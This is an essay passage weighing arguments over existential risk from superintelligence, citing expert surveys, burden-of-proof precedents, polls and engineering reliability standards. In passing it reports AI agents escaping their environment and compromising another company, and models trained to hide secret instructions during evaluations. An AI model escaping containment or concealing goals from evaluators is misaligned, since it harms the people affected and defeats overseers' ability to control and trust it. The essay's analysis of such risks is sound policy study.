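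Yampolskiy also quotes Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, who objects that doomsday scenarios involve "a long sequence of if-then contingencies", any one of which could fail. This is a good reason to distrust very high estimates, but a poor one for dismissing the danger. Suppose the scenario has four steps, each with a 50% chance of happening given the ones before it. The chance of all four is 0.5^4, or about 6%. At 30% each, it is still 0.8%. So someone who thinks every step will probably fail can still reach a probability of catastrophe that few people would ignore.

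### What informed people estimate

Several insiders gave estimates of the danger in September 2026. The head of alignment science at Anthropic wrote on X that he put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, also gave at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). The safety researcher Paul Christiano gave no figure but saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Even Dean Ball, who objected to the 2025 Statement and now works at OpenAI, called a loss of control "entirely possible if we do not act" (Axios, 2026, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

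Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes the Anthropic post to attack it. She argues that a figure such as 10% sounds scientific and gives authority to a claim that no data support. She is right that nobody calculated the figure from data. Her article also shows how easily such figures change when repeated, since a few lines later she changes "within the next decade" to "by 2030".

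Surveys include people who would not have volunteered an opinion. In the best-known one, the research group AI Impacts invited about 20,000 AI researchers in 2023 and received answers from 2,778. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 of them gave a probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question set no deadline. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Answers ranged from 0% to 100%, and a minority of very high ones raised the mean well above the median.

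A newer source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes it as a regular survey of computer scientists, economists, technologists, the general public and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. In 2025 it drew on over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the panel's latest figures on catastrophe, from May and June 2026. The institute asked, for two scenarios, how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks by that year.

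| Median expert forecast of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the rapid scenario, the same experts gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe this large from any cause by 2100, so they regard AI as the main danger of the century if it advances quickly.

These figures do not measure premise 1 exactly, because they leave out a loss of control that kills few people and might include a disaster that involves no loss of control. The forecasts also take people's reactions into account. Some forecasters gave lower numbers because they expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first, so it would be unfair to use their numbers to argue that such rules are unnecessary.

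A more basic reason to treat all such numbers as weak evidence is that nobody has a track record at predicting human extinction. People who forecast well over short periods also disagree with specialists. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that in a 2022 tournament, the median specialist gave a 6% chance of extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the middle 90% of the tournament's answers ranged from less than one in a million to 37%, according to a comment under *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*. Individuals are not consistent either. MIRI quotes Geoffrey Hinton as giving 10% over 20 years and, at another time, "more than 50%" with no deadline. Jan Leike, who once helped lead OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence, said only that the probability was between 10% and 90%.

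**Selection** is another problem. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined the AI Impacts invitation because he thought many of the questions took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk" perspective. If other sceptics did the same, the results are too high. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that it compared the demographics of people who did and did not answer, but two people of the same age and profession can hold opposite views about extinction. An extreme case of selection is a self-selected audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, whose mean estimate was 50.5%.

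**Wording** may matter even more. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025) describes an experiment in which respondents gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 when they answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X", the median was about one in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Many people evidently have no settled estimate, so their answers depend on the format of the question.

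Agreement between estimates can also mislead. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) found that AI models' answers to a similar question cluster around 10%, with the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models learned from text in which people discuss such figures, so their agreement probably reflects that discussion and adds little to it.

Expert opinion is still useful even though precise estimates are unreliable, because premise 1 requires only that people who understand the technology take the danger seriously. Many do, including some who helped invent it and some whose salaries depend on it. The people who are worried are not generally bad judges of AI, either. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* looked at a group in which three quarters gave more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from human-level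 AI, and found that the group's median forecasts for AI research benchmarks were mostly accurate. This is evidence that they are not cranks, but it does not confirm their fears, because predicting a test score a year ahead is much easier than predicting the fate of humanity.

A person's greatest worry about AI is often a likely harm, such as disinformation, and that person may still think there is a 5% chance of something far worse. So a survey of researchers' greatest worries can seem to count against an existential danger that they still consider possible. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that a team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers what worries them most about AI, and that existential threats were not the main answer.

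### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer the most developed alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" to mean that it is a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and that its largest effects will take decades to arrive. The term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

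They distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into products and getting people to use the products, and argue that each stage has its own speed limit. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. The software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the condition. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because developers could let them learn on real roads only as fast as safety allowed.

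If these limits hold, people will give AI systems power gradually and will have years to find the systems' faults. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's risks come mainly from deployment, so rapid progress in the laboratory worries them much less than it worries MIRI. They also reject the idea of a sudden jump to vastly superhuman ability and consider superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized".

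Their evidence concerns organisations that choose whether to adopt AI. It is less reassuring about loss of control, because a system can break into people's computers without their having adopted it. Axios describes an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and compromised the AI company Hugging Face. MIRI would add that companies build AI to change the world, and so give it the access it needs to do so. Slow adoption in hospitals does not guarantee slow adoption inside AI companies, where a dangerous system would first exist.

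Narayanan and Kapoor also say that they are describing the median outcome, cannot be certain of it, and have not tried to quantify probabilities. Someone can accept their median and still believe that there is a one-in-twenty chance of catastrophe. To refute premise 1, they would have to show that the probability of the bad outcomes is negligible. Their historical examples cannot show this, because technologies such as electricity could not make plans of their own.

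They do argue against acting on a small chance. They warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal, and they prefer to make society more resilient. This is mainly an objection to the remedy, and it is stronger against a general stop on frontier AI than against a halt limited to superintelligence. As Mowshowitz pointed out, the narrower halt does little harm if superintelligence is far off.

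Rapid progress in AI does not by itself refute the normal-technology view. Narayanan and Kapoor allow that AI methods may improve suddenly, and they say their argument for slow effects would hold even if developers could speed up progress in methods without limit. But because the argument rests on slow adoption, it gives no assurance that a dangerous system will be slow to appear in a laboratory.

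Other sceptics object that the scenario is speculation. In an exchange under *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, one complains that his opponent will not estimate rates from historical trends, offers no other basis for them, and may have nothing but "logical possibility" to go on. The charge is partly fair, because the evidence gets thinner as MIRI's argument proceeds. Training observably rewards behaviour, and researchers have trained models that kept secret instructions hidden during evaluations. But nobody has observed a system that could overpower humanity, and MIRI itself says that a theory of how such a system would behave could be tested only once. Still, MIRI describes a route to the danger whose early steps have some support, which makes it more than a logical possibility. Nor has anyone refuted it as physicists refuted the fear of igniting the atmosphere, by calculating where the process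 would stop.

### Cowen and Alexander on deep uncertainty

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) doubts that anyone can usefully assess such scenarios. He points out that when the printing press and fossil fuels were new, nobody had much idea of the changes they would bring. He recommends "radical agnosticism", under which every specific scenario, including extinction, is pretty unlikely. He adds that it is easier to destroy than to create, so a story in which AI kills everyone is much easier to tell than one in which a complicated society adapts. He thinks this is why people who argue about the future for long enough talk themselves into pessimism, and that society should "take the plunge" with AI.

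Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (MR is Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution). The fallacy is to reason that because nobody has any idea what will happen, everything will be fine. Alexander could not tell exactly how Cowen got from uncertainty to safety, so he considered several possibilities.

Cowen may be relying on a base rate, the frequency of an outcome in similar past cases. On this reasoning, no major invention has killed everyone, so the estimated chance that AI will do so should start near zero. Alexander answers that one could equally compare superintelligence to the arrival of a more intelligent species, and that in human evolution such species replaced their predecessors about a dozen times. His account of prehistory is loose, because an ancestor that gradually evolves into its successor has not been wiped out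 by it. But his point is only that choosing one comparison over the other requires an argument, which Cowen does not give.

Or perhaps Cowen thinks that extinction has a chance of about 1% because it is just one of a hundred possible outcomes. Alexander asks the reader to imagine an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders looking for uranium, and the list could go on indefinitely. Adding peaceful stories does not make an attack less likely.

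A third possibility is that Cowen treats anything unproven as impossible. Alexander recalls experts saying early in the coronavirus pandemic that there was no evidence of transmission between people, before anyone had studied the question.

Like the list of a hundred outcomes, Alexander's own rule for total uncertainty gives answers that depend on how one divides up the future. He says that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. But a person who knows nothing about AI can't give 50% each to the statements that it will kill everyone, that it will leave everyone alive and rich, and that it will change very little, because at most one of them can be true. His case doesn't rely on this rule, since he puts the risk of extinction at 33% and accepts that any such figure needs specific reasons.

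A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential Risk, AI* more usefully concluded that radical uncertainty should make optimists more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic. Cowen's remark about easy stories is a good reason to lower MIRI's 90%, but it doesn't support an estimate of one in a million, because anyone that confident of safety is also claiming to foresee the future. Uncertainty alone doesn't make a danger credible. If it did, we would need to take precautions against the alien starship before anyone had seen it. But when a plausible mechanism has already been proposed and nobody has refuted it, uncertainty is a reason not to round the probability down to zero, and that is enough for premise 1.

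Another of Cowen's arguments does not depend on the probability of extinction. He imagines being asked whether he would board a plane without knowing whether it could land safely. He replies that staying put is not an option, because the stability of recent decades is ending anyway, and that people should at least get something in return for the upheaval. He relies partly on the claims that China would otherwise take the lead and that international cooperation is hopeless, neither of which matters in the ideal case. He is right that a world without superintelligence would also be unpredictable, but people in that world could still correct many of their mistakes, which they could not do after a loss of control.

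## Who must prove what, and how strongly

If superintelligence credibly threatens an irreversible catastrophe, but nobody can prove that it is safe or deadly, premise 2 requires its builders to first show that the risk is tolerably small. This requirement combines three rules. The burden of proof determines who must supply the evidence, and therefore who loses if it is missing. The standard of proof determines how strong the evidence must be. The default determines what happens before anyone has proved anything.

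Who has the burden of proof, how strong the proof must be, and what happens before a decision can vary independently. In English courts, someone suing over a broken contract and a prosecutor in a murder trial both have the burden of proof. But the person suing only has to show that the claim is more likely true than false, while the prosecutor has to make the jury sure. And a defendant presumed innocent may still spend months in prison awaiting trial.

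### When the burden matters

The space shuttle *Challenger* exploded after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023) retells the argument of the previous day. Roger Boisjoly and four other engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the rubber seals in the booster rockets, warned that freezing weather made a launch too dangerous. Their managers agreed at first, but overruled them after a NASA official asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. The seals failed in the cold. Boisjoly later told the presidential commission that engineers normally had to show that a launch was safe, but that night they had to prove it was unsafe.

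Reversing the burden of proof decided the outcome only because neither side could prove its case. No shuttle had ever launched in such cold, and the seals had shown damage after warm launches as well as cool ones. If tests had shown that the seals always failed in frost, the engineers would have met even the reversed burden, and the shuttle would have stayed on the ground. If dozens of shuttles had flown safely in frost, NASA would have launched under either rule.

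### Unequal errors

When the evidence is inconclusive, any rule will sometimes lead to mistakes, so it makes sense to choose one that makes the worse kind of mistake less often. Price takes two examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms treat many people who turn out to be well, because missing a heart attack is worse than an unnecessary test. Criminal courts acquit some guilty people, because convicting an innocent person is worse.

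Simple arithmetic shows how strong the evidence has to be. Suppose that going ahead with superintelligence gains B if it turns out safe and loses L if it ends in catastrophe, both measured against waiting, and that the probability of catastrophe is p. The expected gain from going ahead is

(1 − p)B − pL,

which is positive only if

p < B/(B + L).

If L equals B, going ahead is worthwhile as long as p is below 50%. If L is ten times B, the limit is about 9%, and if L is a thousand times B, it is about 0.1%. The same formula applies to the legal maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. A juror who accepts that ratio should convict only if the chance of innocence is below 1/11, or about 9%.

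A ratio of a thousand is plausible. If a halt would delay the benefits by ten years, humanity would lose 10,000 years of its future through a loss of control, and all these years are equally valuable, then L is a thousand times B. People who care about millions of years of descendants would set a much lower limit. For the 70-year-old with cancer, who may lose the same few years either way, the limit is near 50%. The limit therefore depends on whose interests count, which no calculation can settle.

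*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad, fifty times the 0.1% limit. At 5%, going ahead would be worthwhile only if L were less than 19 times B. But the researchers were estimating the risk from future AI advances in general, some of which might follow years of safety research. The formula also holds only if waiting avoids the catastrophe altogether. If waiting only reduces the risk from p to q, a halt is worthwhile roughly when (p − q)L is greater than B. With L at a thousand times B, the halt would have to cut the risk by more than about 0.1 percentage points.

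The default matters so much because nobody knows p. If plausible estimates run from 0.01% to 10%, the limit of 0.1% lies inside that range, so the formula can't settle whether to build. Developers then follow the default, whether that is to build or to wait.

Someone willing to average the estimates can avoid this impasse. A person who is 90% confident in the estimate of 0.01%, and gives the remaining 10% to the estimate of 10%, should act on an average of about 1%, which is ten times the limit. When the limit is this low, even an estimate that the person thinks is probably wrong can justify waiting. Any frightening story could do the same if premise 1 did not require critics to show first that the threat is credible.

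Price wants a much stricter limit than 0.1%. He suggests a crude upper bound of about one in 10 million, the rate of serious accidents per commercial flight, for a technology that threatens the species. Stuart Russell has also proposed numerical limits. But Price's slogan, "Big bang, low bar", is about when to take a risk seriously, and he does not ask for a halt. Taking a risk seriously takes some attention and research money. Halting means giving up much more, so it needs a stronger argument.

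### Why developers should carry the burden

The formula sets a standard of proof but leaves open who must supply the evidence. One reason to require it from the developers is that they know the most. Christopher Weeramantry, a Sri Lankan judge, made this argument when New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice (1995) to reopen an earlier case about French nuclear testing. New Zealand was objecting to France's underground tests at two Pacific atolls, Mururoa and Fangataufa. Weeramantry thought the court should reopen the case, and wrote that people who complain of irreversible damage may struggle to prove it because the other side holds most of the information. New Zealand said that France had allowed only three limited investigations of Mururoa and none of Fangataufa, the site of the larger explosions.

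Under Weeramantry's remedy, critics must first show that the danger is "within the bounds of reasonable possibility". The burden of proof then shifts to those who call the activity safe, and a court may protect the critics provisionally until the full evidence is available. He was in the minority. The International Court of Justice rejected New Zealand's request by 12 votes to 3 because the earlier case had concerned atmospheric tests.

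He did not need to shift the burden of proof to reach his conclusion. He left it on New Zealand but required only a prima facie case, one strong enough to stand until someone answers it, and he found that New Zealand had made one. So a party that bears the burden can still win if the standard of proof is low enough.

Weeramantry's two steps correspond to premises 1 and 2, but his point about information applies only partly. AI companies hold training records and test results that outsiders lack, but the most important information, about which goals a grown system has acquired, may not exist. A government can make a company hand over its files without shifting the burden of proof, but that won't produce research nobody has done. Putting the burden on developers gives them a reason to do that research, as Sachs argued about chemicals, and they have the models, computers and staff for it.

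Another reason is that developers profit. On its own, this is a better argument for making them pay for the evidence than for stopping them when it is missing, since a charity building the same system would create the same danger. Profit matters more because it could not cover the worst damage. The law lets firms sell many products without prior approval and makes them pay if someone is hurt. The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1984 that this gives firms too little reason to take care when the damage could exceed everything they own. No company could pay for a permanent loss of control, and there might be no court left to order payment. A company that stands to profit is also tempted to read ambiguous results favourably, so someone else has to judge the evidence even if the company supplies it.

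Miotti (2025) argues in *Taking control* that AI companies' own safety policies put the burden of proof on the wrong side. Under a "responsible scaling policy", a company tests its models for dangerous abilities, and by his account development continues unless auditors have clear evidence of danger. He adds that nobody has a complete list of dangerous abilities or reliable tests for them. Testers may therefore find no danger only because they looked for the wrong thing, and the policy would still let the company continue.

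The most important reason is that other people bear the risk without having agreed to it. Not every risk can require everyone's consent, or nobody could drive a car. People tolerate each other's driving because the risk to any one person is small, most of them also benefit from cars, and the law punishes recklessness. Superintelligence might benefit nearly everyone too, but its critics credibly claim that the risk is large, and nobody can opt out of it. A halt would also affect people who have not agreed to it, including patients hoping for a cure. Many moral philosophers think that endangering people is worse than failing to help them, which would favour the halt. Those who judge acts only by their results reject that distinction.

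### What the polls show about consent

Nobody can ask eight billion people for permission, so the nearest substitute is a decision by elected governments. Opinion polls give a rough idea of what voters would accept, though nearly all recent ones cover only Americans. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a late September survey of 1,000 registered voters by the communications firm Bryson Gillette. The survey defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. Of the voters surveyed, 58% opposed companies building it, and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it.

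*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), a national survey of adults released on 30 September, found that 30% wanted companies to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated" and another 47% wanted them to slow down. In the survey, 86% favoured making companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September, likewise found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten US adults want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control.

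Some polls have found more support for stopping. In a survey reported by the Future of Life Institute (2025), just under two thirds of adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. In September 2026, Common Dreams reported that the progressive firm Data for Progress had polled over 1,300 voters and found that more than two thirds backed the proposal in Congress to pause AI development until guardrails exist and to ban superintelligence. Because the proposal combines two policies, the poll does not show how many voters would support either alone.

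A June poll explains much of the variation, because the same people answered several versions of the question. AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports the answers of 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels, with a margin of error of 4.2 points.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Companies should not build systems smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
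| Formal safety review before release, similar to that for new drugs, or light-touch oversight | 68% review, 20% light touch |
| Temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| The same ban, or mandatory guardrails | 21% ban, 66% guardrails |

*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute's own report on the poll, interprets the 63% more as a refusal to leave AI unregulated than as a call for prohibition. That seems right, since support for the same ban fell by two thirds when people could choose guardrails instead.

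The 21% shouldn't be cited as support for a halt on superintelligence, though, because the ban in the poll was much wider and covered every system more powerful than today's. The guardrails option also included measures to prevent AI from "evading human control", and anyone who believes such measures would work has no need for a halt. The 82% is closer to premise 2, but people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, and this one didn't mention any downsides. So American voters broadly accept that developers should demonstrate control first, but are much less sure about stopping AI development to enforce this. The polls also don't measure informed consent, because few respondents will have thought hard about the danger or the benefits.

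### How drug and chemical laws divide the burden

Representative Casar complained that no other industry sets its own risk tolerance. Drug and chemical laws only partly support this, because they have placed the burden of proof on both companies and regulators.

American drug law changed after two disasters. In 1937 a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, and the following year Congress required manufacturers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. An application still took effect automatically after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected, so the default favoured manufacturers. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept the sedative thalidomide off the market by repeatedly returning the application as incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. Elsewhere, thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children.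 Congress responded in 1962 by requiring manufacturers to get the FDA's approval before selling a new drug and to provide "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that it works.

For chemicals, the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 put most of the burden on the regulator. About 60,000 chemicals already in use stayed on the market. To ban one, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to show that it posed an "unreasonable risk" and choose the least burdensome adequate remedy. The agency generally needed some evidence of risk or wide exposure even to order tests, and that evidence was hard to get without tests. In 1989, after ten years of work, the agency banned most uses of asbestos, and two years later a federal court overturned most of the ban. It was already well established that asbestos causes cancer, but the agency lost mainly because it had not met the high standard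 of proof for showing that milder measures would fail. Congress relaxed the standard of proof in 2016.

The European Union's REACH regulation, in force since 2007, is based on the rule "no data, no market". Companies that make or import at least one tonne of a chemical per year must register it with data on its hazards.

| Law | Who carries the burden | What they must show | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
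| US drug law since 1962 | Manufacturer | Effectiveness, and safety in proportion to the benefit | Drug stays off the market |
| REACH registration | Manufacturer or importer | Required data on hazards and safe use | No data, no sale |
| Original US chemicals law, for existing chemicals | EPA | Unreasonable risk, and no milder adequate remedy | Chemical stays on the market |
| Halt on superintelligence | Developer | Tolerably small risk of catastrophe | No development |

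REACH is less strict than its slogan. Chemicals already on the market could stay there while companies gathered data, in some cases until 2018, and authorities that want to restrict a chemical must still show that it poses an unacceptable risk. Placing the burden of proof on companies also achieves little if nobody checks their work. In 2018 Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment found that about a third of the registration files it had examined for high-volume chemicals did not meet the requirements.

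Drug law is the best precedent for premise 2, but a halt is stricter. A drug company may make a new compound and test it on animals and then on volunteers before it has shown that the drug is safe enough to sell. This is reasonable because an untested drug in a laboratory endangers few people, all of whom can refuse it. A superintelligence might escape control before its release, and a rule that applied only to sales would then come too late.

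The drawback of this stricter default is that developers under a halt would have to argue from theory and from weaker systems, whereas drug manufacturers can get the evidence they need from trials. Critics already blame drug approval for the deaths of patients who were waiting, and a burden of proof that no developer could meet would be open to a much bigger complaint of the same kind.

### The case for burdening the critics

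In 2004, Max More proposed the proactionary principle as a rival to the precautionary principle. More is a philosopher in the transhumanist movement, which hopes to improve human beings through technology. His principle starts from the value of people's freedom to innovate. It places the burden of proof on those who want to restrict innovation and requires them to count the harm a restriction would do, including lost opportunities. Defenders point out that technology has reduced disease and poverty, and that regulators might have prevented much of this progress by asking for proof in advance.

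That record comes from technologies whose failures people survived and learned from. Steam boilers exploded for decades, and engineers used the accidents to write better rules. A technology whose first serious failure was final would leave no such record, so the successes of other technologies are weak evidence about it. More's longer version of the principle also gives irreversible effects priority over temporary ones. He could therefore accept strong measures against a loss of control if critics showed that the threat was real. He would then disagree with the precautionary argument mostly about how strong the critics' initial case must be, and Weeramantry's two steps already require critics to make one.

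A related objection comes from liberal political philosophy. John Stuart Mill wrote in 1869 that the burden of proof lies with those who argue for a restriction or prohibition. But in *On Liberty*, ten years earlier, he had denied that liberty covers conduct that carries a "definite risk of damage" to other people. He thought that if a man is about to step onto a bridge that is dangerous but not certain to collapse, others should warn him and then let him choose, because the risk is his own. The builders of superintelligence would be risking everyone else's lives too, and a general presumption of liberty does not give them a right to do that. A sceptic can still say that the risk is not "definite", which is a fair challenge to premise 1.

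Others object that premise 2 demands the impossible, because nobody can prove a negative. This would be decisive if developers had to prove that there was no risk at all, but a standard such as 0.1% only requires them to show that the risk is below that level. Drug trials can provide this kind of evidence. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none of them dies of it, statisticians can conclude with 95% confidence that it kills fewer than about one patient in 1,000. Regulators such as the FDA also accept some risk, approving drugs with known dangers when the benefits are large enough.

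The objection still partly holds for superintelligence, since nobody can run 3,000 trials to see how many end in catastrophe. Developers would need another kind of evidence, such as an understanding of why the system could not escape control. If no such evidence were possible, a conditional halt would amount to a permanent ban. Supporters of the halt should admit this, but they can answer that a developer's inability to show that a danger is small does not make it smaller. The hardship to the developer also matters less than the risk to everyone else. Whether the benefits everyone would lose outweigh that risk is a harder question, and the answer again depends on the ratio of L to B.

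Finally, some people think that arguing about the burden of proof is a waste of time, because no experiment can show where it belongs and people tend to assign it to whichever side they already oppose. They are right about factual debates, since whether a superintelligence would escape control does not depend on who has to prove it. But a government has to choose a default, because developers will either continue or stop while the argument goes on. It can choose for better reasons than habit or taste by asking how much worse a catastrophe would be than a delay, and how much a delay would reduce the chance of a catastrophe.

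## How bridges and aircraft are shown to be safe

Supporters of premise 2 often say that developers of superintelligence should have to meet the same standard as makers of bridges and airliners. Engineers in both fields design to published limits on the probability of failure, so anyone can check the comparison against those limits. The limits are strict, but they cover fewer kinds of failure than most people assume, and testing alone could not confirm that a design meets the strictest of them.

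### Loads, strength and the reliability index

A bridge has to carry loads, which include its own weight, traffic, wind and snow. The load a part can bear without breaking is called its resistance. Both are uncertain, because steel varies between batches and nobody knows how strong the worst storm of the next 50 years will be. Engineers used to cover this uncertainty with a single safety factor. A beam with a safety factor of 2 could carry twice the expected load. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Eurocodes reliability basics* explains that this one number had to allow for everything engineers did not know. Designers now use several factors, called partial factors. They multiply each load by one factor, divide the strength of each material by another, and check that the part would still hold. For example, the European rules recommend treating a bridge's own weight and its road traffic as 35% heavier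 than estimated, and its concrete as a third weaker.

These rules are the Eurocodes, a set of ten standards for buildings and civil engineering works. CEN's *Eurocode* (2002), from the European Committee for Standardization, sets out the basis for the rest, including a measure of safety called the reliability index, or β. Let R be the resistance of a part and E the effect of the loads on it. The part fails if the margin R − E falls to zero or below. If this margin follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

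β = μ/σ, and the probability of failure is Φ(−β),

where Φ(x) is the share of the bell curve that lies below x standard deviations from the mean. The index therefore counts how many standard deviations separate the average margin from failure. Suppose that the heaviest load on a beam in 50 years averages 500 kilonewtons, with a standard deviation of 80, and that the beam's resistance averages 880, with a standard deviation of 60. The average margin is 380. If load and resistance vary independently, the standard deviation of the margin is √(80² + 60²), or 100. So β is 3.8, and the beam has about a 7 in 100,000 chance of failing.

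The British edition of the standard, BSI (2002), recommends this value, 3.8 over 50 years, as the minimum for parts of ordinary structures such as homes and offices. Where a collapse could kill many people, as in a grandstand, the minimum is 4.3, which means a chance of failure of about 9 in a million. The one-year equivalent of 3.8 is 4.7, or a little over one in a million. Over 50 independent years, that adds up to roughly the same 7 in 100,000.

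How safe a structure must be depends partly on cost. A guideline from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on foundations and other structures in the ground gives the simplest form of the calculation (JRC, 2024). The designer minimises the cost of construction plus the probability of failure times the cost of failure, while keeping that probability within a limit set to protect human life. Suppose an extra €10,000 of steel would cut the chance of a collapse from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. The steel is worth buying if a collapse would cost more than about €11 million. Engineers accept a lower safety target for existing structures, because strengthening an old bridge usually costs more than making a new one stronger.

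### What the bridge figure leaves out

The most important omission is human error. BSI warns that the real frequency of failure depends significantly on mistakes, which partial factors do not account for. A contractor who leaves out half the bolts can make a structure unsafe whatever value of β it was designed for. CEN assumes that qualified people design and build the structure, that others supervise them, and that the owner maintains it and uses it as the designer intended. The engineers Thorburn and MacArthur thought that gross error in design or construction was the greatest risk to public safety, and that too much emphasis on partial factors hid this risk.

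Engineers guard against error by checking. For the most serious class of structure, BSI recommends that a separate organisation check the calculations and a third party inspect the construction. Investigators could probably learn more from the mistakes that checks miss. According to Ren et al. (2024), investigators in the construction industry mostly stop once they have identified a "design error" or "construction error", whereas those in aviation and nuclear power have done more to trace the conditions that lead people to make such errors.

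The target also applies to a single part, such as a beam or a connection, not to the whole structure. The structure is normally safer than its parts, because other parts can take over the load when one fails. Actual designs also vary widely. When JRC calculated the index for typical parts under the choices made by individual European countries, the results ranged from 2.9 to 6.8, which correspond to probabilities of failure from about 1 in 500 to less than 1 in 100 billion.

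Code committees mostly chose partial factors that reproduced designs already known to work, and engineers did not find the target failure probability by counting collapses. BSI explains that most of the factors come from "calibration to a long experience of building tradition", and calls the failure probabilities "notional". Vrouwenvelder (2023), in *Target reliability in (building) codes of practice*, dates the first formal targets in building codes to after 1985, when people had been building sound bridges for generations. According to the JRC guideline, designers also make cautious simplifications at almost every step, such as rounding dimensions up and ignoring the strength that steel still has after it begins to stretch. Gross errors aside, structures therefore seem to fail less often than the calculations predict.

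The index is still useful because it lets engineers compare designs and keep safety consistent across materials. But a driver on a new bridge relies less on the figure of 7 in 100,000 than on the bridge's resemblance to thousands of others that are still standing. CEN leaves unusual forms of construction to additional expert judgement, and notes that dams and nuclear installations might need separate rules.

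### The one-in-a-billion rule for aircraft

Aviation regulators set a far lower limit on the probability of failures in aircraft systems, such as flight controls and hydraulics. The FAA's advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes one accepted way for airliner manufacturers to comply with the US rule. Manufacturers list the ways a system could fail, called failure conditions, and rank each by the severity of its effects. The acceptable probability is lower for failure conditions with worse effects.

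| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

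A catastrophic failure in an aircraft must be "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it to happen during the whole working life of all aircraft of that type. Separately, no single failure may cause a catastrophe.

The billion comes from work on the supersonic airliner Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and that faults in aircraft systems caused about 10% of them. They reasoned that a new aircraft should do no worse, so its systems should cause fewer than one severe accident per 10 million hours. Adding up every hazard to check this total proved impractical. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

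10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The 10% and the 100 were rough guesses applied to the accident rate at the time, so one in a billion is a share of a risk the public already faced. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the numbers because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that the European regulator plans to apply the rule to electric air taxis carrying passengers over congested areas.

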